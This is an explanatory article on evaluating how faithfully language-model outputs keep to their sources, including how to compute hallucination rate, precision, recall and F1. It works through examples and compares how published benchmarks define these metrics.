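# Splitting a Faithfulness Score into Hallucination Rate, Precision and Recall

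## What a faithfulness score measures and why one number is not enough

A faithfulness score measures how closely a generated text keeps to its source material. Today, a large language model usually writes the text. It may condense a news article into a sentence, answer a customer's question from passages retrieved by a search tool, or turn a table of statistics into a match report. Someone then has to decide whether the result is fit to use, and mistakes can be serious. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) mentions summaries of patient information forms, where an invented detail could put the patient at risk.

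A text based on source material can make statements that the material does not support, and it can omit things the reader needed. Many faithfulness scores measure only the unsupported statements, and others combine them with omissions into one number. Evaluators can avoid both shortcomings by reporting three numbers. The hallucination rate is the share of the text's statements that the material does not support, precision is the share that it does support, and recall is the share of the material's statements that the text conveys.

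### Source, output and verdicts

The source is the material the model works from, and the output is the text it generates. Evaluators compare the two by breaking them into facts, which are short, self-contained statements that a person can check one at a time. Facts are also called atomic facts, claims or nuggets. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit because one sentence can mix supported facts with unsupported ones. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 facts per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences were mixed in this way.

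Each output fact then gets one of three verdicts. It is supported if the source implies it, so paraphrases and sound inferences count. It is contradicted if the source conflicts with it, and absent if the source does neither. In an example from Ji and colleagues, an article on vaccines reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that puts the approval in 2021 contains a contradicted fact. A summary that says China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an absent one, because the article mentions trials but not China. Much of the literature calls contradicted content intrinsic hallucination and absent content extrinsic hallucination.

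### Faithfulness and factuality

None of these verdicts depends on whether the fact is true, because faithfulness is agreement with the source. Agreement with the world is called factuality. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a passage in which water has a smell. A summary that calls water odorless is correct but unfaithful to the passage. By the same reasoning, a summary that repeats the passage's mistake is faithful even though it is false.

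True statements that are missing from the source are more common, and it is harder to decide how to treat them. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a news article about the London mayoral contest that never gives the year of the election. One model added "2016", which was correct. *Sticking to the Facts* (Tian, Narayan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where the source is a small table about a man named Frank Lino, with his date and place of birth and a photo caption that mentions the FBI. A model described him as a criminal defense attorney. The human-written description says he was a captain in the Bonanno crime family who later became an informant. A faithfulness score treats his real career and the invented one the same way, because the table mentions neither.

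Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault to add a true statement that isn't in the source. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they make for a better summary, since human writers also draw on background knowledge. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019), Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues were stricter and told their human judges to count any addition against a text, even a true and valuable one. Ji and colleagues found little tolerance for additions in summaries and descriptions of tables, but more in open-ended conversation, where a model should also be engaging.

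Counting benign additions as hallucinations can change a model's ranking. Bao and colleagues had annotators mark hallucinations in summaries by ten models, with a separate "benign" label for additions that a reader would accept or welcome. Without benign cases, 62.3% of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained a clear or questionable hallucination, and the model ranked fifth. With benign cases included, the figure rose to 83.6% and the model fell to joint seventh. The rates are this high because the team deliberately picked summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. A strict faithfulness measure counts even a true addition as unsupported. Checking whether the addition is true takes evidence from outside the source.

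### Precision and recall

Precision and recall come from the study of search engines. Suppose a collection holds 16 documents relevant to a query, and a search returns 10 documents, 8 of them relevant. Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the search returned, here 8 out of 16, or 50%. An engine can get perfect recall with very low precision by returning the whole collection, or perfect precision with very low recall by returning only one relevant document.

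For generated text, the facts in the output take the place of the returned documents, and the source facts that the output should convey take the place of the relevant ones. The analogy is a little loose, because a search engine can only return documents that exist, whereas a model can write a fact that isn't in its source. Precision and recall still separate the two kinds of error in the same way. In *XQDT* (2026), a method for checking texts against data, an extra item lowers only precision, an omitted item lowers only recall, and an item that the output gets wrong lowers both.

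People who write prompts already treat adding facts and omitting them as separate errors. For example, a prompt in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) for turning database entries into sentences has a separate rule forbidding each.

### Two kinds of single score

The simplest faithfulness score is a rating, often from 1 to 5, by a person or another language model. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (Jing, Billa and Godbout, 2024) gives a typical set of grading instructions, written for texts at a travel company. A 5 means the grader can verify everything in the output from the source, and a 1 means most or all of it can't be verified. The grader checks facts, adjectives, outside knowledge and whether the style matches the source, so a 3 could reflect a wrong price or an unsuitable tone.

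Omissions can also affect a faithfulness score. Suppose the source is a weather record with four facts: a high of 12 degrees, a westerly wind, an 80% chance of rain and an overcast sky. One output gives all four but adds that the rain will turn to snow and that the mountain road will close. Another gives only the temperature and the sky. A grader using a five-point scale could reasonably give both a 3, although the first could keep a cyclist at home because of an invented road closure and the second could leave one unprepared for rain.

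A grader that strictly follows an instruction to score faithfulness should not mark down the short forecast, since everything in it is correct. Graders sometimes penalize omissions anyway. Jing and colleagues had models grade 1,393 single sentences taken from texts that were faithful to their sources, so each should have earned a 5. GPT-4, the best grader in the test, gave 6.8% of them a 1, the rating that the study's instructions reserve for text that is mostly or wholly made up. It did so mainly because the sentences were incomplete. For example, it objected to one sentence for missing the essence of the conversation. The set-up is partly to blame, because a single sentence from a summary is bound to leave things out.

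The other common score is the share of output facts that the source supports. This is precision, though papers often call it faithfulness. It is easier to interpret than a rating, because anyone can check the list of facts to see which ones failed. It also distinguishes the two forecasts, since the long one has 4 supported facts out of 6, or 67%, and the short one has 2 out of 2. But the short forecast gets a perfect score without mentioning rain, and a model could score well by hardly answering at all. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) uses a faithfulness scale on which 100% means no fabrications, so a model that refused every question would score 100%.

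### How the supported share became the usual score

Researchers were already measuring additions and omissions separately in 2017. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) had neural networks write reports of basketball games from tables of statistics, and trained another program to extract the facts from the reports. They compared the extracted facts with the game table, which gave a precision. To see whether the system had selected the facts a human would select, they also compared the extracted facts with those in a professional writer's report of the same game, which gave a second precision and a recall.

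A simple fill-in-the-blanks program was almost never wrong, with 99.3% of its facts matching the table. Only 18.5% of them also appeared in the human report, because the program listed statistics indiscriminately, but this also meant it covered 64.7% of what the human had chosen to mention. The best neural system matched the table 71.8% of the time and covered just 27.2% of the human's selection. Recall was measured against the human-written report, so facts in the table that the writer had left out did not count towards it.

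Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*, represented each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as Brad Pitt, born in, 1963. If the generated summary has 1961 instead, their accuracy score is 0, while ROUGE, a widely used measure of word overlap between two texts, is still 0.83. Their score was also a precision, but they compared the output with a human-written summary instead of the source, and counted only output facts for which that summary had a fact with the same subject and relation. A wrong birth year therefore lowered the score, but an invented marriage had no effect if the human summary did not mention a spouse. To test the measure, they asked people to rate texts from 1 to 5 and to give a 1 to any text without checkable claims, so a text that was wrong throughout and a text with nothing to check could get the same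 rating.

A human-written text is an awkward standard when its author knew more than the source contained. Dhingra and colleagues examined a collection of Wikipedia biographies paired with tables and found that 62% of the biographies mentioned something that was not in the table. They developed PARENT, a measure that compares the output with both the table and the human-written text. It counts short sequences of words instead of facts. For precision, a sequence is credited if it occurs in the human text or if the table probably implies it. Recall measures how much of the table and of the human text the output covers. In one of their examples, the subject is Michael Dahlquist, a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. ROUGE gives 0.77 to an output that puts him in the Grateful Dead and 0.79 to one that only calls him a drummer. PARENT separates them somewhat better, at 0.76 and 0.82. But it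 combines precision and recall into a single score, so a reader who sees only the 0.76 cannot tell whether the output named the wrong band or left the band out.

Maynez and colleagues made the distinction between faithful and factual text central to the discussion, and they counted hallucinations by whole summary. Three annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, and a summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked at least one of the same words. Between 73% and 79% of the summaries from each of four systems were hallucinated, as were 77% of those written by the BBC's own journalists. The journalists had presumably added things they knew to be true, but for the systems, more than 90% of the content they added that was not in the article was false. Each summary was classed as either hallucinated or not, so one with a single unsupported word counted the same as a complete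 fabrication.

FActScore removed that limitation by counting facts. Min and colleagues asked models for biographies of 183 people, broke each biography into facts, and computed the percentage that Wikipedia supported. In their opening illustration, one text scores 66.7% and another 10%, while an all-or-nothing verdict would have given both zero. Human annotators' judgments produced scores of 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Because the models did not have to work from Wikipedia, these scores are closer to measuring factuality than faithfulness. The same calculation works with any source, and a program could do it inexpensively. Later tools such as *OpenFActScore* (2025) keep the same definition.

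Min and colleagues stated that their score measures precision and left recall for future work. According to Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, the share of claims supported by the source has become a standard way to evaluate text written from a source, usually with no count of what is missing. Santillana could count the missing facts in explanations of Formula 1 race decisions because fixed rules applied to the timing data yield a full list of the facts each explanation should cover. In Spanish, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same precision, 84.1% and 84.5%, but DeepSeek's explanations conveyed 71.9% of the listed facts and Gemini's 45.1%.

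## How to calculate the three quantities and how they are related

To calculate hallucination rate, precision and recall, an evaluator has to list the facts in the output and check each against the source, and also list facts from the source and check each against the output. The source list can include every fact or only the key facts, meaning those important enough that the output should convey them.

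Checking the output facts gives three counts: S supported, C contradicted and A absent. Checking the source facts gives K, the number that the output conveys out of the M on the list. The formulas are:

- Precision = S / (S + C + A)
- Hallucination rate = (C + A) / (S + C + A)
- Recall = K / M

Many papers also combine precision and recall into a score called F1, their harmonic mean:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

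The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a text can't have a high F1 if either is low.

### The ferry example

Suppose a model has to summarize a short incident report about a ferry called the Alder. The extractor, which is the person or program that breaks a text into facts, finds ten in the report:

1. The Alder left Port Reed at 08:10.
2. It left on 3 May.
3. It carried 112 passengers.
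4. It carried 9 crew.
5. Its engine failed at 08:40.
6. A tug towed it back to port.
7. It was back by 10:15.
8. Two passengers received treatment.
9. Their injuries were minor.
10. The operator cancelled its other sailings that day.

Output A contains eight facts:

| Fact in output A | Verdict | Source fact conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| The engine failed at 08:40 | Supported | 5 |
| The ferry lost engine power | Supported | 5 |
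| It had 112 passengers on board | Supported | 3 |
| A tug towed it back to port | Supported | 6 |
| Two passengers received treatment | Supported | 8 |
| The operator cancelled its other sailings that day | Supported | 10 |
| The ferry got back at 11:15 | Contradicted | None |
| The engine had a service a week before | Absent | None |

The source supports six of the output's eight facts, so precision is 6/8, or 75%, and the hallucination rate is 2/8, or 25%. Two of the supported facts report the same engine failure, so the output conveys five of the ten source facts, and recall is 50%. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / 1.25, or 0.60.

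Output B contains only two facts, that the engine failed at 08:40 and that a tug towed the ferry back. Its precision is 100%, its hallucination rate is zero, its recall is 20% and its F1 is 0.33. An ordinary average of precision and recall would be almost the same for both outputs, at 0.63 for A and 0.60 for B.

Like any single score, F1 can be the same for outputs with different errors. Suppose an output contains ten facts, six of them supported, and conveys six of the ten source facts. Its precision and recall are both 60%, so its F1 is 0.60, the same as output A's. But 40% of its facts are unsupported, compared with 25% of output A's.

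F1 can also reverse a ranking by precision. In Santillana's motor-racing test in Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision of six models (88.7%) but the lowest F1 (0.61), because it conveyed only 46.2% of the listed facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision (81.5%) but the highest F1 (0.83), with a recall of 84.4%.

### Three names, two numbers

Every output fact gets exactly one verdict, so the supported, contradicted and absent facts together make up the whole list. Precision and the hallucination rate divide that list between them and always add up to one:

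- Hallucination rate = 1 − precision

Precision and the hallucination rate add up to 100%, as 75% and 25% do for output A, so reporting both gives no more information than reporting one. Recall and either one of these are therefore the only two independent quantities among the three.

As in document search, precision can be high while recall is low, as with Output B, or the reverse. An output that copied the whole incident report and added 90 invented facts would have perfect recall but only 10% precision. The two are linked only at zero, because an output with no supported facts can't convey any source facts.

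Splitting the hallucination rate into contradicted and absent facts adds information. Output A has one of each, so each rate is 12.5%. The contradicted arrival time must be wrong if the report is right, but the engine service, which is only absent from the report, may have happened.

Hallucination rate and precision add up to 1 only if both use the same list of output facts, the same verdicts, the same standard and the same denominator, and the hallucination rate includes both contradicted and absent facts. Published measures break several of these conditions, often under the same name.

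When an output contains no facts, as in a refusal to answer, precision and the hallucination rate are both zero divided by zero, while recall is zero. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026), a study of reports on evidence from phones, marks a measure as not applicable when its denominator is zero. Setting both precision and the hallucination rate to zero instead breaks the identity that they sum to 1, and setting precision to 100% gives a refusal a perfect score.

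### Why recall needs its own count

In document search, precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of relevant documents that the engine returns. With two texts, the numerators can differ because the facts don't always match one to one. Output A has six supported facts but conveys five source facts. The opposite can happen too. "The Alder left Port Reed at 08:10 on 3 May" might be listed as one output fact, although it conveys two source facts.

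Some definitions use the shared numerator anyway. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a metric called factual correctness, which breaks a response and a reference into claims and calculates both precision and recall from one count of true positives. The documentation for the *factual correctness* metric in the software library Ragas defines true positives as claims in the response that are present in the reference. With the incident report as the reference, output A has six true positives and misses five source facts. Recall is then 6/(6 + 5), or 55%, with a denominator of 11 although the source list has only ten facts.

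A model could inflate its recall under the shared count by repeating itself. If output A restated the engine failure five more times, the shared count would raise its recall to 11/16, or 69%, even though the output would convey no new facts. The shared count can also understate recall. An output with only the departure sentence conveys two of the ten source facts, for a recall of 20%, but the shared count gives 1/(1 + 8), or 11%.

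*WildGraphBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by matching in each direction separately. Some of its questions ask a system to summarize a topic from long, messy web pages, and it scores the answer against a list of statements from Wikipedia. A listed statement earns credit once if any statement in the output matches it, however many do. A statement in the output earns credit once if it matches anything on the list. Under these rules, the padded version of output A keeps its recall of 50%, but its precision still rises from 75% to 85% because 11 of its 13 facts are now supported. The scores therefore also depend on how the extractor handles repeats.

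### Contradicted and absent facts counted separately

Several papers use "hallucination" for only one kind of unsupported fact. *MRAG-Suite* (Ji, 2025) tests systems that answer questions using images and text found by a search. A checker, which can be a person or a program, labels each claim in the answer as entailed (supported by the sources), neutral (absent from them) or contradicted. Faithfulness is the share of claims labeled entailed, so it equals precision. The hallucination rate is the share labeled neutral, which leaves out contradicted claims.

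By this definition, output A has a faithfulness of 75% and a hallucination rate of 12.5%. The remaining 12.5% is the wrong arrival time, which lowers faithfulness but doesn't count as a hallucination. A system could therefore reduce its hallucination rate by contradicting the source where it previously added information.

Santillana takes the opposite approach and reports a "hard hallucination" rate that covers only contradicted claims. In one example, GPT-5.4-mini described two drivers' duel over the timing of their pit stops. The race data supported six of its eight claims and contradicted one, the claim that a driver's move had failed. Precision was therefore 75% and the hard hallucination rate 12.5%, the same as for output A. Precision and the hard hallucination rate add up to 100% if every error is a contradiction. This happened when Santillana planted errors in texts written from a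 template, where 59.3% of the claims were supported and 40.7% contradicted.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports two hallucination rates for systems that answer legal questions by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search tool finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The ordinary rate counts both claims that contradict the evidence and claims absent from it, while the strict rate counts only contradictions. For questions on the EU's data protection regulation, GPT-5 with a search tool called E5 had an ordinary rate of 5.6% and a strict rate of 1.5%. If the figures are comparable, most of its unsupported claims went beyond the evidence without contradicting it.

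The ordinary and strict hallucination rates may not be comparable. Contradicted claims are a subset of unsupported ones, so the strict rate can't exceed the ordinary rate. Yet for questions on a French-language civil code, GPT-5 with BM25, a keyword search method, had an ordinary rate of 1.2% and a strict rate of 6.1%. The two rates are probably based on different verdicts or standards. Ji's results have a similar problem. Faithfulness and the neutral share can't add up to more than 100%, but for Claude 3.5 on one set of image questions they are 39.5% and 85.1%. Adding up the published shares is a quick way to check whether a results table is consistent with its own definitions.

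The identity also fails when there is a fourth verdict, such as the category for overstated or incomplete claims in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*. Suppose output A had said the sailings were cancelled for the whole week instead of one day, and the checker had called that an overstatement. Its grounding rate (the supported share) would be 5/8, its hallucination rate would still be 2/8, and its overclaim rate, which is counted separately, would be 1/8. The study also excludes some claims from the denominator, so its rates are shares of the remaining claims.

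Even in large samples, the hallucination rate can change noticeably depending on whether it counts claims that a checker can't settle. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports on 85,022 claims by groups of language models answering general-knowledge questions. Of these, 77,293 were supported, 5,540 were hallucinated and 2,189 were unverifiable. Precision is 90.9% of all claims. The hallucination rate is 6.5% if unverifiable claims don't count as hallucinations and 9.1% if they do.

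### A different standard

Many question-answering tests include a model answer, a complete and correct answer prepared in advance, so output facts can also be checked against that. Each fact can then agree with the retrieved passages, the model answer, both or neither.

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGCHECKER*, built a set of metrics on these combinations. They tested eight RAG systems on 4,162 questions in ten subject areas, from finance to novels. The retrieved passages are the source, and a language model served as both extractor and checker. Their main metrics for the output are:

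- Faithfulness: the share of output facts that the passages support. This is precision in the ordinary sense, with the source as the standard.
- Precision: the share of output facts that the model answer supports. A clearer name is answer precision.
- Hallucination: the share that neither the passages nor the model answer supports.
- Self-knowledge: the share that the model answer supports but the passages don't, so the language model presumably knew it already.
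- Noise sensitivity: the share that the passages support but the model answer doesn't. Ru and colleagues report it separately for relevant passages, which contain at least one fact from the model answer, and irrelevant ones.
- Recall: the share of the model answer's facts that the output conveys.

Their results for GPT-4 with BM25 show how the metrics fit together. The systems date from 2024 and are long out of date, but the arithmetic is the same for any system. All the figures are percentages of output facts:

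| | Model answer supports it | Model answer doesn't support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages support it | 57.6 | 30.3 (noise sensitivity, 26.2 + 4.1) | 87.9 (faithfulness) |
| Passages don't support it | 3.4 (self-knowledge) | 8.7 (hallucination) | 12.1 |
| Total | 61.0 (answer precision) | 39.0 | 100 |

Ru and colleagues don't report the 57.6, which is answer precision minus self-knowledge (61.0 − 3.4). The right-hand column adds up to 39.0 (8.7 + 26.2 + 4.1), as it should, since answer precision is 61.0 and the two must total 100. The row of facts missing from the passages adds up to 12.1 (8.7 + 3.4), which is 100 minus the faithfulness of 87.9.

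This system's hallucination rate is 8.7% by Ru and colleagues' definition, 12.1% if the only standard is the passages, and 39.0% if it is the model answer. All three are fair to report, but only the 12.1% rate equals one minus faithfulness.

Faithfulness, hallucination and self-knowledge add up to 100, to within 0.1 points, for all eight systems. The sum for answer precision is equally close for the four systems that use GPT-4 or Llama3-70B, but 0.6 to 1.3 points short for the four that use Llama3-8B or Mixtral. Ru and colleagues don't explain the shortfall. They also report an F1 of 50.3 for GPT-4 with BM25, while the harmonic mean of the printed precision and recall is 54.8, probably because they calculated F1 for each answer and then averaged the results.

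A system with high faithfulness can have low recall. Llama3-70B with the E5-Mistral search tool had the highest faithfulness of the eight systems, 95.9%, but its recall was only 50.4%. The retrieved passages contained 83.5% of the facts in the reference answers, so the search missed about a sixth of them, and Llama3-70B left out many more that were in the passages.

Ru and colleagues count an output fact as incorrect whenever it is missing from the model answer. That is too strict for long answers, because a model answer can't list every true and relevant statement. The 30.3% in the table may include useful detail as well as noise.

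Ru and colleagues also asked annotators to compare 280 pairs of answers. The faithfulness metric from Ragas, which is the share of claims that can be inferred from the passages, correlated at only 0.08 with the annotators' overall preference. Ru and colleagues' own overall metric reached 0.62, and two annotators' judgments correlated at 0.70. The annotators could see GPT-4's comparisons with the model answer, which favors measures based on that answer, but the share of supported claims was still a very poor guide to which answer they preferred.

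*WildGraphBench* shows more clearly why low answer precision should not be read as hallucination. Wang and colleagues describe their precision as a measure of the hallucination rate, but they calculate it against a list of statements from one section of a Wikipedia article. They also scored human answers to a subset of the questions, which had a precision of 12.6%. It is much more likely that people included true information that the Wikipedia section left out than that they hallucinated 87% of what they wrote. The human answers also conveyed 38.6% of the listed statements, while no automatic system conveyed more than 10.5%.

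Other evaluators check unsupported facts against outside evidence. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) gave 230 financial questions to 18 combinations of a language model and the software that lets it search and calculate. The source is the trace, a log of everything the tools returned. A claim counts as hallucinated only if the trace doesn't support it and outside evidence refutes it. Claims that the trace supports are "grounded", and the rest are either true but ungrounded or impossible to verify.

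This definition can change which model has the lower hallucination rate. GPT-6 Astra had 83.83% of its claims grounded in the trace and 0.03% hallucinated. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in a program called Pi, had 96.54% grounded and 0.62% hallucinated, about 20 times Astra's rate. If every claim not grounded in the trace counted as a hallucination, the rates would be 16.17% for Astra and 3.46% for DeepSeek.

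Most of the difference comes from claims that were true but ungrounded, which made up 14.78% of Astra's total and 1.48% of DeepSeek's. In one answer, Astra correctly explained that the cost of capital includes both lenders' interest and investors' expected returns, but this wasn't in its search results. Zhou and colleagues argue that calling every ungrounded claim a hallucination would raise too many false alarms, since about 91% of Astra's turned out to be true. That is a good reason to check whether ungrounded claims are true, but doing so makes the hallucination rate a partial measure of factuality, because false claims that are in the trace don't count. For example, one answer repeated an inflation figure of 3% from someone's reading notes on a book that actually gives about 2.5%, and the claim was still classified as grounded.

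### Rates per fact and per output

All the rates so far are shares of facts. A person who reads a single answer may care more about the chance that it contains any unsupported fact. Many papers also call this the hallucination rate. It is the number of outputs with at least one unsupported fact divided by the total number of outputs.

The two rates can be very far apart. If each fact has a probability h of being unsupported, and the facts in an output are independent, an output with n facts has at least one unsupported fact with probability:

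- 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

With an error rate of 2% per fact, the chance that an output contains at least one error is 10% for 5 facts, 33% for 20 and 87% for 100. A longer output is more likely to contain an error even if each fact is just as reliable.

Das and colleagues found that two systems with different hallucination rates had hallucinated claims in the same share of their answers. On the data protection questions, GPT-5 with BM25 wrote 17.9 claims per answer on average, and 1.5% of them were hallucinated. GPT-4 with E5 wrote 6.9 claims per answer, and 3.0% were hallucinated. Each system had at least one hallucinated claim in 30 of its 149 answers (20.1%). Those 30 answers contained a total of 51 hallucinated claims for GPT-5 and 33 for GPT-4.

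In *AgenticFinBench*, which system looks better depends on whether the hallucination rate is calculated per claim or per answer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote 126.8 claims per answer in Pi and 41.6 in another program, WorkBuddy. Its hallucination rate per claim was lower in Pi (0.62% against 0.92%), but its rate per answer was higher (41.7% against 27.4%). Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting both, because the per-claim rate shows how dense the errors are and the per-answer rate shows how many answers they affect.

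Errors aren't independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. A system that misreads a question will often get several facts wrong in the same answer. On the civil code questions in Das and colleagues' study, Llama3-8B with BM25 hallucinated 17.9% of its claims and averaged 6.1 claims per answer. The formula predicts that 70% of its answers would contain an error, but only 45.8% did. Differences in answer length explain some of the gap, but the errors were also clustered, with two or more in 44 of the 168 answers.

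A rate per output also doesn't show how many hallucinations each faulty output contains. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) describes a test in which three tools answered questions about a set of documents. Gemini had hallucinations in 4 of 10 responses and ChatGPT in 6 of 15, so both had a rate of 40%. But Gemini's faulty responses averaged four hallucinations each, and ChatGPT's averaged 1.5. Across all responses, that is 1.6 per response for Gemini and 0.6 for ChatGPT, although the samples are very small.

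*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examines how often models that write code refer to software packages that don't exist. Its two rates are the share of package references that are invented and the share of generations that contain at least one invented reference. A refusal contains no references, so it lowers the second rate but doesn't affect the first. GPT-5.4-mini, at its lowest reasoning setting, refused or returned no usable code 31.51% of the time. If a model did so equally often and invented a package in 10% of its remaining generations, its rate over all generations would be just under 7%.

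Two other papers define the hallucination rate without counting facts. In *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of how well medical assistants remember a patient's details, it is the share of wrong answers that aren't refusals. A system that gives 99 correct answers and one confident wrong one has a hallucination rate of 100%. A system that gets 50 wrong, 25 of them by declining to answer, has a rate of 50%. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate as 100 minus a model's score on a task. An open-ended answer rated 4 out of 5 therefore counts as 20% hallucinated, even if it lost the point only for ignoring an instruction about length.

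### What papers mean by each name

The definitions below show what each paper counts and what it divides by. "Facts" includes what the papers call claims or statements.

| Name in the paper | Paper | What it counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-level hallucination rate | Das and colleagues | Contradicted and absent output facts | All output facts |
| Strict claim-level hallucination rate | Das and colleagues | Contradicted output facts | All output facts |
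| Answer-level hallucination rate | Das and colleagues | Outputs with at least one contradicted or absent fact | All outputs |
| Hallucination rate | Ji | Absent output facts | All output facts |
| Hard hallucination rate | Santillana | Contradicted output facts | All output facts |
| Hallucination | Ru and colleagues | Output facts that neither the passages nor the model answer supports | All output facts |
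| Hallucination rate | Zhou and colleagues | Output facts that the trace doesn't support and outside evidence refutes | All output facts |
| Hallucination rate | *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* | Contradicted and unsupported output facts, without overstated ones | Output facts left after exclusions |
| Generation-level rate | *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | Generations with at least one invented package | All generations, including refusals |
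| Hallucination rate | *MedMemoryBench* | Wrong answers that aren't refusals | All wrong answers |
| Hallucination rate | Wu and colleagues | 100 minus the task score | No count of facts |
| Faithfulness | Ru and colleagues; Ji; Santillana | Supported output facts | All output facts |
| Precision | Ru and colleagues | Output facts that the model answer supports | All output facts |
| Precision | Wang and colleagues | Output facts that match a listed Wikipedia statement | All output facts |
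| Recall | Santillana | Listed source facts that the output conveys | All listed source facts |
| Recall | Ru and colleagues | Model-answer facts that the output conveys | All model-answer facts |
| Recall | OECD | Output facts that the reference supports | Those facts plus the reference facts that the output misses |
| Claim recall | Ru and colleagues | Model-answer facts that the retrieved passages contain | All model-answer facts |
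| Claim recall | Ji | Key facts from a reference answer that the output conveys | All key facts from the reference answer |

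## How to list the facts in a text

Precision, the hallucination rate and recall are all calculated by dividing by the number of facts in a list, so the extractor that makes the list influences the score before anyone checks a fact. Today the extractor is usually a language model with written instructions and a few examples. It makes choices when it splits sentences into single statements, replaces pronouns and vague references, keeps qualifiers, drops what nobody can check and merges duplicates.

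In the ferry example, different lists give output A different scores although neither text changes:

| Change to the lists | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6/8 (75%) | 5/10 (50%) |
| Merge the output's two statements about the engine failure | 5/7 (71%) | 5/10 (50%) |
| Split "It had 112 passengers on board" into "It had passengers on board" and "There were 112 of them" | 7/9 (78%) | 5/10 (50%) |
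| Merge source facts 8 and 9 into "Two passengers received treatment for minor injuries" | 6/8 (75%) | 4/9 (44%) |

Changing how the output's facts are listed doesn't affect recall, because the output still conveys the same source facts. Merging source facts 8 and 9 lowers recall, because output A includes the treatment but not that the injuries were minor, so it doesn't convey the whole combined fact.

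In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) calculated FActScore seven times for biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models, changing only the extraction method. Depending on the method, the average number of facts per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest score came from a method based on a grammatical parser. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", which Wikipedia is unlikely to support. The scores from the other six methods were between 33.0% and 35.3%.

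Splitting the text more finely didn't consistently raise or lower the score. The methods that produced the fewest and the most facts per biography both averaged 33.0%. The choice of method could still change a ranking. GPT-4's biographies scored 2.6 to 4.0 points higher than ChatGPT's with six of the methods, but 1.2 points lower with the parser.

### Splitting sentences into single statements

The main reason to split a long statement is that a checker can miss an error in it. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), strong evidence for two parts of a three-part claim can outweigh a contradiction of the third, and the checker then marks the whole claim as supported. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the same pattern. Splitting also shows which part is wrong.

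It's less clear when to stop splitting. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This splits naturally into one statement per state, but an extractor could also list "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". The paper's criteria for a good list therefore don't include how finely the text is split.

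Wanner and colleagues favor the finest split. They borrow the philosopher Bertrand Russell's idea that a basic fact gives one property of a thing or one relation between things. They measure quality by the average number of extracted statements per biography that the original sentences support. Their own method averaged 42.3, and the coarsest averaged 20.0. This number can rise just because statements are split further, so it can't show when a list is fine enough.

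Splitting a text too finely produces overlapping statements. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that an extractor called SAFE had listed four statements about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a museum about Napoleon, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best such museums in the world. If the source mentions the museum but not its reputation, only the first two statements are supported, so precision is 50%. If the extractor had listed only the last statement, which includes the other three, precision would be zero.

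A manual inspection in *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a system for checking biomedical answers, found that 12 of 50 lists split facts too much and 8 split them too little. *MedRAGChecker* treats the extra splitting as harmless to answer-level scores because a checker can still verify both halves. That may be true when the score is an all-or-nothing verdict, but the ferry table shows that extra splitting changes a score calculated as a share of facts.

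Evaluators can control the level of detail better with examples than with instructions. Two methods that Wanner and colleagues tested had different instructions but the same examples, and they produced similar lists. Extracting facts one sentence at a time also works better than extracting them all in one pass. It did so consistently when *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared extractors with 635 fact lists written by people. The best version used Gemini 3 Pro to rewrite each sentence to stand alone and then split it into facts, and it reached an F1 of 81.8.

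### Replacing pronouns and vague references

A checker can't verify "It was back by 10:15" without knowing what "it" refers to. The extractor therefore has to add context, which researchers call decontextualization. Song and colleagues give their extractor up to three sentences before the current one and one after, so that it can resolve pronouns while extracting facts.

If a fact identifies a person only by name, evidence about someone else with that name could confirm it. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses this problem for a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. The fact should say "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer", but it should not add her date of birth and her club, because the evidence would then have to confirm those as well. Gunjal and Durrett call a fact "molecular" if it can stand alone with as little added information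 as possible.

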